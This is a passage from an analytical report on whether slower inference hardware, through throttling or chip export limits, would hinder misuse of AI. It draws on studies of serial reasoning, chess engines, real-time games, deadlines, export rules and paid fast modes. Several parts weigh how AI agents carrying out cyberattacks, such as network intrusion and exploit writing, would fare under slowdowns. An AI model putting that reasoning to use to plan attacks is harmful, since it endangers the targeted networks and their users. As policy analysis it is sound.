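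They also tested longer runs on one of the tasks, a machine-learning problem. Extending an agent's run from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. On that task, a twofold slowdown under a 12-hour deadline would lower a lone agent's average score by less than a point. This is compatible with the results of McFadyen and colleagues, because 6 hours may be long past the point where starting another run helps more than extending the first. *When Agents Slow Down* proposes finding that point by estimating how much an agent still gains as its run continues.

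### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Complexity theory gives a reason why some tasks need one long run. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately within TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

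Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes this limit, because each new token can build on all the earlier ones. With enough tokens, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on arithmetic problems and found that transformers needed the written steps for the three that are inherently serial. The model therefore takes sequential steps by writing tokens one after another, and serial speed determines how fast it can take them.

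*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines such problems precisely. A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of N, and a depth (the number of gates in its longest chain) that grows no faster than a power of log N. Any other problem is inherently serial. The paper illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many people could fill in different squares at once, while in a hard one each square depends on others. Adding people speeds up only the easy puzzle, even though both may take the same total work.

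One hypothesis is that many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and long chains of decisions, are inherently serial and therefore cannot be solved by more parallel computation alone. It rests on the unproved but widely held belief that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial. A program can replace sequential work by guessing whole sequences in parallel and checking each one, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

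*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze-like problem to show that repeated attempts can't always make up for shorter reasoning. The AI model receives a shuffled list of connections and has to work out which of two end points a starting point leads to. In a simplified mathematical model of chain of thought, when the connections form two separate paths of L links each, L − 1 steps always give the right answer, while (L − 2)/2 steps do no better than a coin toss. If a deadline allows just enough steps at normal speed, a slowdown of slightly more than twofold reduces the AI model to guessing, and taking a majority vote among any number of such guesses doesn't improve its accuracy.

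They then trained small transformers on mazes with several junctions. Models that had learned to write only the shortest route succeeded about as often as random choices at each junction would. For a maze of depth d, that probability is 1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d − 1)). At depth 3, it is 2.1%, close to the rate in the exploit example, so about 77 attempts give an 80% chance of success. At depth 5, the same chance requires more than 1,200 attempts. A model that had learned to explore and backtrack solved the depth-5 mazes every time with a single longer chain of thought.

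Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and extra attempts shorter than that helped little. Once the reasoning chains were long enough, spending tokens on more attempts helped more than lengthening the chains, as in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison. An older result about code generation suggests how steeply success can rise with length while chains are still too short. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that the success rate of OpenAI's Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain. At that rate, five more operations would require about 30 to 240 times as many attempts.

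The theory implies a minimum completion time for a chip that runs each copy of a model slowly but can run many copies at once. If a task needs L tokens in strict sequence and each copy generates v tokens per second, no number of copies can finish it in less than L ÷ v seconds, barring a lucky guess. If all 2.16 million tokens in the opening example had to come in sequence, a thousand copies running at one eighth of normal speed would each be a quarter of the way through after 24 hours.

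Real tasks are probably less strict than this. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that their argument concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. An agent can also leave searching the maze or simulating the particles to an ordinary program, which the throttle does not slow. Only the reasoning it can't hand over has to pass through the model token by token, and nobody seems to have measured how much of a cyberattack consists of such reasoning.

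### Which tasks lose most

Policies can slow individual answers, reduce total throughput, or both. Throttling memory bandwidth slows every answer, but an operator with room for larger batches can recover much of the lost throughput. Limiting how many chips someone may own reduces throughput but leaves each answer about as fast as before, unless the operator was using many chips to produce each answer.

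Lower throughput reduces performance most on tasks made up of many short attempts, each unlikely to succeed and easy to check, such as searching thousands of programs for inputs that crash them. An attacker with an eighth of the throughput searches about an eighth as many programs by the same date. Low serial speed hardly matters as long as each search finishes in time.

Lower serial speed reduces performance most on long tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as moving through a company's network with passwords stolen along the way. McFadyen and colleagues did not include cyber tasks in their comparison of long and short runs, but the software tasks that most resemble them gained much less from splitting than the two sets of questions did. Defenders may also notice a hundred copies attacking the same network sooner than they would notice one.

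Neither cut does much to hinder a user who wants a few pages of advice on a biological or chemical weapon. Even a slow chip can produce an answer that short within the hour, and extra attempts help little because the user can't tell which of 80 answers is right without a laboratory.

Many cyberattacks combine parallel and serial work, and an attacker can often do the parallel part in advance. The attacker can spend weeks searching for a flaw on slow chips if nobody else knows about it. Once the attacker uses the flaw and the defenders begin to respond, the remaining steps mostly have to be done one after another, so serial speed matters most.

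## Experiments in which the model races a clock

In the experiments on token budgets and repeated attempts, the task did not change while the model worked. A faulty program, for example, has the same fault after an hour as after a minute. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls such an environment synchronous, because it changes only when the agent acts. A real-time environment changes on its own schedule, whether or not the agent has chosen an action.

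Each change therefore acts as a deadline for one decision. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second, in an environment that changes every 8 seconds, has 400 tokens for each decision. On a chip with one eighth of the speed, it has 50. In a synchronous environment, the slowed agent could take eight times as long over each decision, but in a real-time one, it can't go back and make the moves it missed. The difference disappears if the environment changes slowly enough. With an hour between changes, the slowed agent has 22,500 tokens per decision, which may be all it needs.

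### Chess engines on a clock

Chess with a clock lies between the two kinds of environment. The position doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has limited time for the whole game. A chess engine is an anytime algorithm that searches possible sequences of moves. Halving its thinking time has the same effect as halving its processor speed, because either way it examines half as many positions.

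In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller made the engine Komodo 9.3 play against a copy of itself that had half as much time, with 3,000 games at each of eight time limits. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* lists the results in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score the following share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win:

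**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))**

| Time per game, reduced from and to | Rating loss (Elo) | Games won by the faster copy | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 10 seconds | 144 | 45% | 49% |
| 80 to 40 seconds | 112 | 37% | 58% |
| 320 to 160 seconds | 93 | 30% | 65% |
| 1,280 to 640 seconds | 59 | 22% | 73% |
| 2,560 to 1,280 seconds | 51 | 19% | 77% |

Each player also received a bonus of 1% of the starting time for every move. According to the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Komodo spent about 50 seconds on a move at the longest limit and looked about 30 half-moves ahead. With half the time, it looked 28 half-moves ahead.

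An eightfold slowdown would weaken Komodo less in a longer game. Adding the losses from three successive halvings of speed gives a drop of about 389 Elo points in an 80-second game and 183 in a 2,560-second game. Against a full-speed copy, the slowed copy would score on average about 10% of the points in the short game and 26% in the long one.

*Useful data*, a page from the wiki of the Stockfish chess engine, describes a test that resembles throttling a chip even more closely. The developers switched off a shortcut in the engine's calculations, which left its evaluation of each position unchanged but cut its speed by 46%, from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million. The slower version lost about 68 rating points. In another test, a copy given eight times as much time gained 218 points, or about 73 for each doubling of time.

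The Stockfish tests also varied the number of processor threads and the amount of memory. Running the engine on eight threads instead of one gained 179 points, about 82% of what it would have gained from eight times as much time. Memory mattered far less than speed. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already examined, and it lost only 11 or 12 points when the table was cut to an eighth of its size.

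Better software can make up for a slowdown too. With one eighth of Stockfish 14's time, Stockfish 17 lost narrowly in the shorter games, by 15 to 18 points. It won in the longer ones, by 7 to 46 points depending on the opening positions. Slowing Stockfish 17 eightfold therefore cancelled roughly the progress of three major versions.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that, over the whole history of computer chess, ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. At that rate, an eightfold cut would lower a rating by about 219 points, almost exactly what Stockfish's developers measured. The strongest engine in that history, from 2019, was rated 3,547, so even slowed eightfold it would have stayed above 3,300, well beyond any human player. A slowdown changes the result of a contest only if the two sides are reasonably close in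 strength.

Conventional chess engines depend on search far more than language models do. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural network that can choose a move with or without search. Its rating is 1,658 without search, the level of a good club player, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Cutting the searches to 10,000 lowers its rating by only 137 points, to 3,114, while a smaller network reaches only 2,873 even with 100,000 searches. On a chip ten times slower, an operator would therefore do better to keep the large network and run fewer searches than to switch to the small one, even if the small one ran ten times as fast.

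### Trading and fighting games

In trading, the price may have changed by the time an order arrives, whereas a chess player who moves in time loses nothing by having thought for longer. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated high-frequency trading in which language models competed for brief opportunities to buy low or sell high. The experiment used models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and varied the models' speed by storing numbers in fewer bits.

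| Model size (parameters) | Average bits per number | Time per decision | Daily yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The larger model earned more as it got faster, until compression damaged it. At 623 milliseconds, with 40% of its layers in 4 bits, its yield dropped to 12.9%, and with 60% in 4 bits, it earned nothing. The smaller model was faster than any profitable version of the larger one but lost money because it often failed to recognize a good trade.

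Read in reverse, the first two rows suggest that slowing the 14-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1.6 removes about a quarter of its profit. The faster version also ran at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, but that probably does not explain its higher profit, since lower precision usually makes a model slightly worse. The experiment has bigger weaknesses. The data cover two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day in August 2024, and real trading firms do not earn 23% a day. The simulator also gives faster agents better prices by a fixed rule, so the benefit of speed is as much an assumption of the test as a finding.

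Kang and colleagues found that faster decisions stopped helping models beyond a certain speed in the video game *Street Fighter*. Each action takes about 200 milliseconds, so a player can use only about five decisions a second. A model with 3 billion parameters got its best rating at 195 milliseconds per decision. One with 1.5 billion took only 142 milliseconds but played worse. The exact optimum is uncertain because they played only 40 matches per pair of models. The 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of matches against its 16-bit version at 200 milliseconds and 72.5% at 222, a difference of three matches.

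So a chip that took 100 milliseconds to produce a decision could run at half speed with no effect on the game. At one eighth speed, it would produce one decision in the time the game allows for four.

### Games that move on while the model thinks

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models cope when a game advances at a fixed rate. The three games involve crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The paper measured time in tokens, so the game moved one step each time the model generated a set number of them. If the model had not decided by then, the character kept going in the same direction or stood still.

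The experiment compared three agents. The first, a planning agent, used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and had no time limit on its reasoning before it gave a series of moves. The second used V3, a DeepSeek model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The third ran both models at once, and V3 could read R1's unfinished reasoning before choosing each move. The table shows scores averaged across the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score.

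| Tokens per step | Equivalent slowdown | Planning agent | Quick agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's performance fell moderately with a twofold slowdown and almost completely with a fourfold one, whereas performance in AISI's cyber tasks fell steadily with each halving. The agent could still reason as well as before, but its plans were out of date by the time it finished them. In one game, the snake kept moving while the model worked out its route, then hit a wall when the model followed that plan. The quick agent lost no performance because its answers fitted into 4,000 tokens, and from the fourfold slowdown onwards it beat the planning agent, which was the stronger reasoner.

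Running both models together preserved almost two thirds of the score under an eightfold slowdown. This uses more computation per step, which an operator with throttled chips may not have. Wen and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the two models took turns and together generated no more tokens than one model alone. With 8,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when both models ran at full speed. Most of the benefit came from the agent's design, which an operator can change without buying hardware.

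In another setup, R1 wrote a program that played the game by itself. In the road-crossing game, at 8,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.70, while R1's own plans scored 0.23. That game is easy to solve by systematic search, though. In the snake game, the program scored 0.18, still far below the quick agent.

The pattern also held for other models. On the hardest version of the road-crossing game, a planning agent using the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to zero with the same eightfold cut, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.93 to 0.05 on the medium version. Tokens were a good substitute for time, since running time on DeepSeek's own service rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token. When Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock and six minutes per step, the planning agent scored 0.12 or less in every game.

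Eightfold slower hardware ruined the planning agent's play because the agent generated very long reasoning for simple moves. Six minutes is already a very long time for one move of a snake, and the 32,000 tokens with which the agent played well take 25 minutes at that service's speed.

### Agents trained for time pressure

Part of the damage may come from how developers usually train agents, which is in synchronous environments that wait for the agent to act. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of the games *Frogger* and *Snake*. One agent learned in synchronous games. Another learned in games that kept running while it reasoned, starting slowly and speeding up during training, and it saw each new state of the board as it reasoned. The researchers then cut the tokens available for reasoning at each step from 400 to 50, as an eightfold slowdown would.

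| Agent | Reward lost on familiar tasks | Reward lost on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| The same, with a second process that acts on its unfinished reasoning | 60% | 52% |
| Trained with a fixed limit on each answer | 43% | 54% |
| Trained for time pressure | 18% | 31% |

The agents lost for different reasons. In the new *Frogger* task, an agent had to cross the road and come back. The agent trained in games that wait for its move won 49% of its games with 400 tokens per step, 8% with 200 and none with 50. In every game it lost, a car hit it while it was still thinking. The agent with a fixed limit always moved in time, but with 50 tokens it made a fatal mistake in 76% of its games. The agent trained for time pressure won 69%, and it lost some games by thinking too long and others by making a wrong move.

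Slower hardware can reduce a model's success at a timed task to zero without impairing its reasoning. Forcing the model to answer in time makes its decisions worse, but training recovers much of the lost performance. Schneider and colleagues did this training on two data-centre GPUs, so adapting a small open model to slow chips would be cheap. A user without access to a model's weights could not train it this way.

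The smaller losses seem to apply only to agents trained at the slower pace. Schneider and colleagues appear to have trained a separate agent for each pace, so the 18% describes an agent already adapted to 50 tokens per step, not one that learned at 400 and was then moved to a throttled chip. An operator could prepare for a throttle they had known about for months, but not for one that slowed their chips in the middle of a run.

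### Agents that lose track of time

Some agents fail against a clock even when they have enough time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes. Both agents used a version of GPT-5.1 that powered ChatGPT at the time. The simulation subtracted time for every message at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of human speech. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated how many seconds remained.

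With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, the same model closed 98% to 100% of its deals. Agents in the timed negotiations without reminders had about as many chances to agree, since they exchanged 6.7 messages on average. They made nearly the same offers as the agents that saw the remaining time, but didn't accept a reasonable offer before time ran out.

A throttle could have a similar effect on an agent that plans its work as if its chip ran at normal speed. The agent would then perform worse than the missing tokens alone would explain. Displaying a clock might be enough to fix this, although Sehgal and colleagues found that the best form of reminder varied from model to model, and that most negotiations failed even with the remaining time in view. Slow hardware caused none of these failures, since the delays depended only on the number of words.

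### Right answers that arrive too late

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied decisions with a hard deadline. Their model supervised a simulated laboratory and had to accept or reject a sample. The experiment continued while the model worked out its answer, and the software rejected the sample if the answer was late. The researchers set all the probabilities and payoffs, so they could calculate the value of every decision exactly.

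An answer of n tokens meets its deadline only if, roughly:

**n ≤ r(s − t₀)**

Here r is the serial speed in tokens per second, t₀ is the time until the first token appears, and s is the deadline in seconds (not a slowdown factor). A model that writes 36 tokens a second after a two-second wait can write about 1,500 tokens before a 45-second deadline.

To test this, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once, and checked which answers arrived within 45 seconds.

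| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each answer (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average wait for the first token | 2.1 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Room for an answer before the deadline | about 1,500 tokens | about 600 tokens |
| Answers with reasoning that arrived on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Of the experiments with a running clock, this one comes closest to slowing the hardware. The model and the decisions stayed the same, but each answer started after a longer wait and appeared at about half the speed. The typical answer at high load was about 1,260 tokens, which fit within the first limit but not the second. Total throughput meanwhile tripled, so someone looking only at the server's output would have concluded that it was doing better.

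When the model answered without reasoning, it needed only seven tokens, and every answer was on time at both loads. Even if everything on the lightly loaded GPU took eight times as long, a seven-token answer would arrive after about 21 seconds, within the 45-second limit. That limit would leave room for only about 130 tokens, far too few for the typical reasoned answer.

The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that 11% of the reasoned answers would be on time at high load, but Barazandeh and colleagues observed 1.4%. The result also depends heavily on the deadline. Answers at high load took 87 seconds on average, so a deadline of several minutes would probably have removed most of the difference.

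### Why late answers may be the most valuable

A deadline can reduce a model's performance by more than the share of late answers suggests, because the late answers can be the more valuable ones. In a separate test, Barazandeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 make 1,200 decisions, with the model itself determining how much it reasoned. They recorded when each answer arrived and then applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds. The late answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones (0.251 against 0.051, measured as the gain over always rejecting the sample). In a smaller repetition, they were worth about three times as much.

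The deadline excluded 55% of the answers but 86% of their total value. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth the most, and none of them arrived in time. Of the answers that did, 96% involved no reasoning. The decisions themselves may explain part of this, because a difficult case can require more reasoning and also offer more to gain from a correct answer.

By the same logic, a slowdown that makes half of an agent's answers late could remove much more than half of what the agent achieves. It could also remove less than half, if the easy cases were the valuable ones.

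More reasoning is therefore not always better when a model faces a deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues note that on the time-sensitive tasks of Gaia2, an agent benchmark with a simulated clock, models did worse at higher reasoning effort than at lower effort. An operator with slow chips can lower the effort setting, or request a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, using the reasoned one if it arrives in time and the quick one otherwise. In the laboratory test, the second method did slightly better than the best single setting at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone.

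Stating the deadline in the request made little difference. The value of the answers that arrived on time changed by at most 0.02, although the test was too small to rule out a change of 0.04. Greenblatt objects that an agent could plan for a small budget if it knew about it. That objection may therefore apply less to single decisions than to long tasks.

### One strong model at two speeds

Barazandeh and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 make the same 480 decisions at standard speed and with accelerated output, which costs twice as much per token. On the hardest third of the decisions, it chose the best action 88% of the time at standard speed and 91% when accelerated. Answer quality was therefore about the same at both speeds, as expected if hardware affects only speed.

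The two speeds of Opus performed differently once there was a deadline. Without one, standard Opus's answers were worth 0.454 per decision, close to the best possible 0.476. With a 2.1-second deadline, that fell to 0.047 because most of its answers were late. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without reasoning, achieved 0.284 under the same deadline. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, accelerated Opus did best of all the models tested. With deadlines of 10 seconds or more, standard Opus was within 0.02 of accelerated Opus, so paying for speed brought almost no benefit.

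For this task, a moderate difference in speed mattered only if the deadline was shorter than about ten seconds. On a chip eight times slower, speed would matter for deadlines of up to perhaps a minute or two. Neither slowdown would matter to someone with an hour for each decision.

### From small models and games to frontier agents

None of these tasks is dangerous, and most of the models were small or are now old. The experiments are most informative about the mechanism, which is that a slowdown hurts performance when it pushes a decision past its deadline. This should also apply to frontier agents. The size of the loss can't be generalized, because it depends on how long the model thinks and how quickly its environment changes.

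Stronger models may lose less when inference is slower, since they can often decide well with little reasoning. In the laboratory task, Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning did nearly as well as Haiku 5.5 with it, and Barazandeh and colleagues detected no effect of the deadline on how much reasoning helped Sonnet. But stronger models are also used for harder problems, which can take longer. At standard speed, Opus needed a median of 2.8 seconds for easy decisions and 7.8 seconds for hard ones.

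Delay also does more harm in games than in most real tasks. A snake runs into a wall if the model does nothing, whereas a hacker's agent can usually do nothing for ten minutes and still have access to the network. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends as much on what happens while the agent is late as on the size of the slowdown.

Suppose an agent inside a company's network needs 3,000 tokens to choose its next step. At 50 tokens per second this takes one minute, and on a chip eight times slower it takes eight. If the defenders change something every hour, both versions act on current information. If they respond within five minutes, the slow version keeps planning for a network that has already changed, like the planning agent in the snake game. When an agent attacks software that nobody is watching, the environment hardly changes while the agent plans, so the results on tokens and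 attempts are a better guide than experiments with a clock.

In any contest, including chess and trading, only relative speed matters. If both copies of Komodo ran on processors eight times slower, neither would have an advantage. Similarly, slowing the defenders' AI systems as much as the attacker's would lose much of the benefit of throttling, except where people or ordinary software do the defending.

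## Chips and services that already run at different speeds

People already run large models on hardware of different speeds. Chinese companies use chips that NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export rules, and some AI companies sell the same model at two speeds. Neither case is an experiment on dangerous tasks. It is hard to tell how much slower hardware affects Chinese companies' models, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their training data, budgets and access to chips. Comparing one company's model at two speeds is easier to interpret because hardly anything else changes.

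### Two chips weakened for China

The first US limits on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose links carried 400 GB per second instead of 900. Its memory bandwidth stayed the same.

Slower links between chips hinder training and prefill much more than decode, because chips exchange much more data in training and prefill. When several chips run Llama3-70B together to write one answer, each exchange is about 16 kilobytes, which the H800's links can carry in less than 0.1 microseconds. Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds for each exchange, so the H800's narrower links add almost no time. A single agent would have written at nearly the same speed on H800s as on H100s.

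A year later, the US government replaced the limit on links with limits on arithmetic, which the H800 exceeded. The rules measure arithmetic as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. NVIDIA's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. NVIDIA cut its next chip for China, the H20, to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 2,368, but gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100.

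The table shows what this means for the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. The last three rows are theoretical limits that ignore the KV cache and software overhead.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Fastest single answer (tokens per second) | 48 | 57 |
| Time to read 100,000 new tokens | 14 seconds | 95 seconds |
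| Requests at once before arithmetic becomes the limit | about 150 | about 18 |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process a long input, but it can generate a single answer slightly faster. Its throughput is lower because far fewer requests are enough to fully occupy its arithmetic units. A company with millions of users could need up to seven times as many H20s as H100s. An attacker running one agent would hardly notice the difference, as long as the server reuses its results for text it has already processed.

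Chinese companies at first rejected NVIDIA's export chips but were reportedly ordering more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that April (NVIDIA, 2025).

### Memory bandwidth in the export rules

On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government did this by notifying companies, and the exact numbers emerged through Intel. The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) relayed a report that Intel had told clients a chip would need a licence in any of three cases:

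- a total memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second
- an input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB per second
- a sum of the two of at least 1,700 GB per second

A chip just below the first limit could generate at most 20 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 57 on an H20. That is slower by a factor of 2.9, and three such chips working in parallel would roughly offset the slowdown.

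In late July 2025, the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, went much further. Officials had refused licences for advanced chips by default. Under the new rule, they review applications case by case for chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second and a TPP below 21,000.

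A chip at that bandwidth limit could generate up to 93 tokens per second with the same model, nearly twice as many as an H100. The rule lists the H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, as an example of a chip that qualifies. The rule also caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to US customers. A chip made only for China, such as the H20, could hardly meet that condition, so the rule favours the faster H200. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications, including memory bandwidth.

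The newest rule covers remote access to chips and doesn't mention memory bandwidth. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

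That is equivalent to about 750 H200s. If each ran its own copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, they could generate 750 answers at once, at up to 69 tokens per second each. A cluster of this size is small for training a frontier model but large for a cyberattack. The threshold limits the total amount of computing and does not slow any individual answer.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States still allowed H200 exports case by case as of 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would bar sales of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. One text of the act before the U.S. Congress and an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June contain the same bandwidth figures that Intel gave its clients. The Office of Senator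 Jim Banks (2026), who sponsors the act, said in July that the act would write the January rule into law. The lower figures would then presumably determine which chips need a licence, and the higher ones which chips can get one.

### What Chinese developers did with weaker chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and designed the model around the chips' slow links. V3 divides much of its work among many small sub-networks on different servers, and DeepSeek limited each token to sub-networks on at most four servers to reduce the data sent between servers.

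DeepSeek also compressed the KV cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. With a 64,000-token context, the chip reads about 4.5 GB of cache for each new token instead of 33 GB, which takes an H20 about 1 millisecond instead of 8. For cache reads, this design change offsets a sevenfold loss of bandwidth. Export limits may not have been the reason for it, since any company that serves long contexts saves money by shrinking the cache.

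Others run DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. US policy targets Huawei's access to fast memory. The United States has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains.

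A shortage of chips has also led to rationing. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its programming interface for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity, but the model's answers did not get worse. A lack of throughput usually limits users' access in this way. Such a shortage offers little protection against the developer itself, or a government with first claim on its servers, because either could run a few long tasks at full speed while ordinary customers wait.

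### Why the lag of open models is weak evidence

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, with a score gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* estimates the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

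Slower hardware probably doesn't explain this months-long lag, because evaluators can run a downloaded model on any chips they like, including unrestricted American ones. The speed of the chips in a Chinese data centre therefore need not affect the model's score.

Raschka's figures give another reason for doubt. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi, although export rules do not restrict Amazon's choice of chips. Computing power for training, data quality and company priorities could all matter more than inference hardware. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback.

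Slow inference can still affect a model's ability indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate large numbers of attempts. A developer whose chips generate half as many attempts in a month can do less of this training before release. Some of the lag could come from this, but the published scores do not show how much.

Outsiders also don't know which chips Chinese developers use. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports, citing data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. Ansari points out that export controls alone provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries, or stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

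The lag would also be a poor measure of safety even if chips explained all of it. An October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The export rules had not kept the model from reaching that level of ability.

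### One model at two speeds

Paid fast modes come closer to isolating speed. Anthropic offers one that makes Claude's output up to 2.5 times faster. It is available for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, and several Opus models, but not for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku.

Vercel, which resells access to Claude, says that fast mode gives each request more computing power. A provider can do this by putting fewer requests in each batch or by spreading the model over more chips. Either way, each chip serves fewer customers, so the price per token goes up.

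When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The multiple had fallen to two by the release of Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The agent from the opening example writes 2.16 million tokens at 50 per second, and at these prices its output alone would cost the following amounts.

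| Service | Price per million output tokens | Time | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, either model | $25 | 12 hours | $54 |
| Fast, Opus 4.6 | $150 | 4.8 hours | $324 |
| Fast, Opus 4.8 | $50 | 4.8 hours | $108 |

At the later price, saving seven hours costs an extra $54. Someone would readily pay that if their exploit would be worthless the next day, but would have no reason to if they could wait. Anthropic charges even less for fast output from the newer Opus 5.5, at $40 per million tokens. If a throttle slowed decode by a factor of 2.5, a provider with enough spare chips could similarly sell customers their old speed at a higher price.

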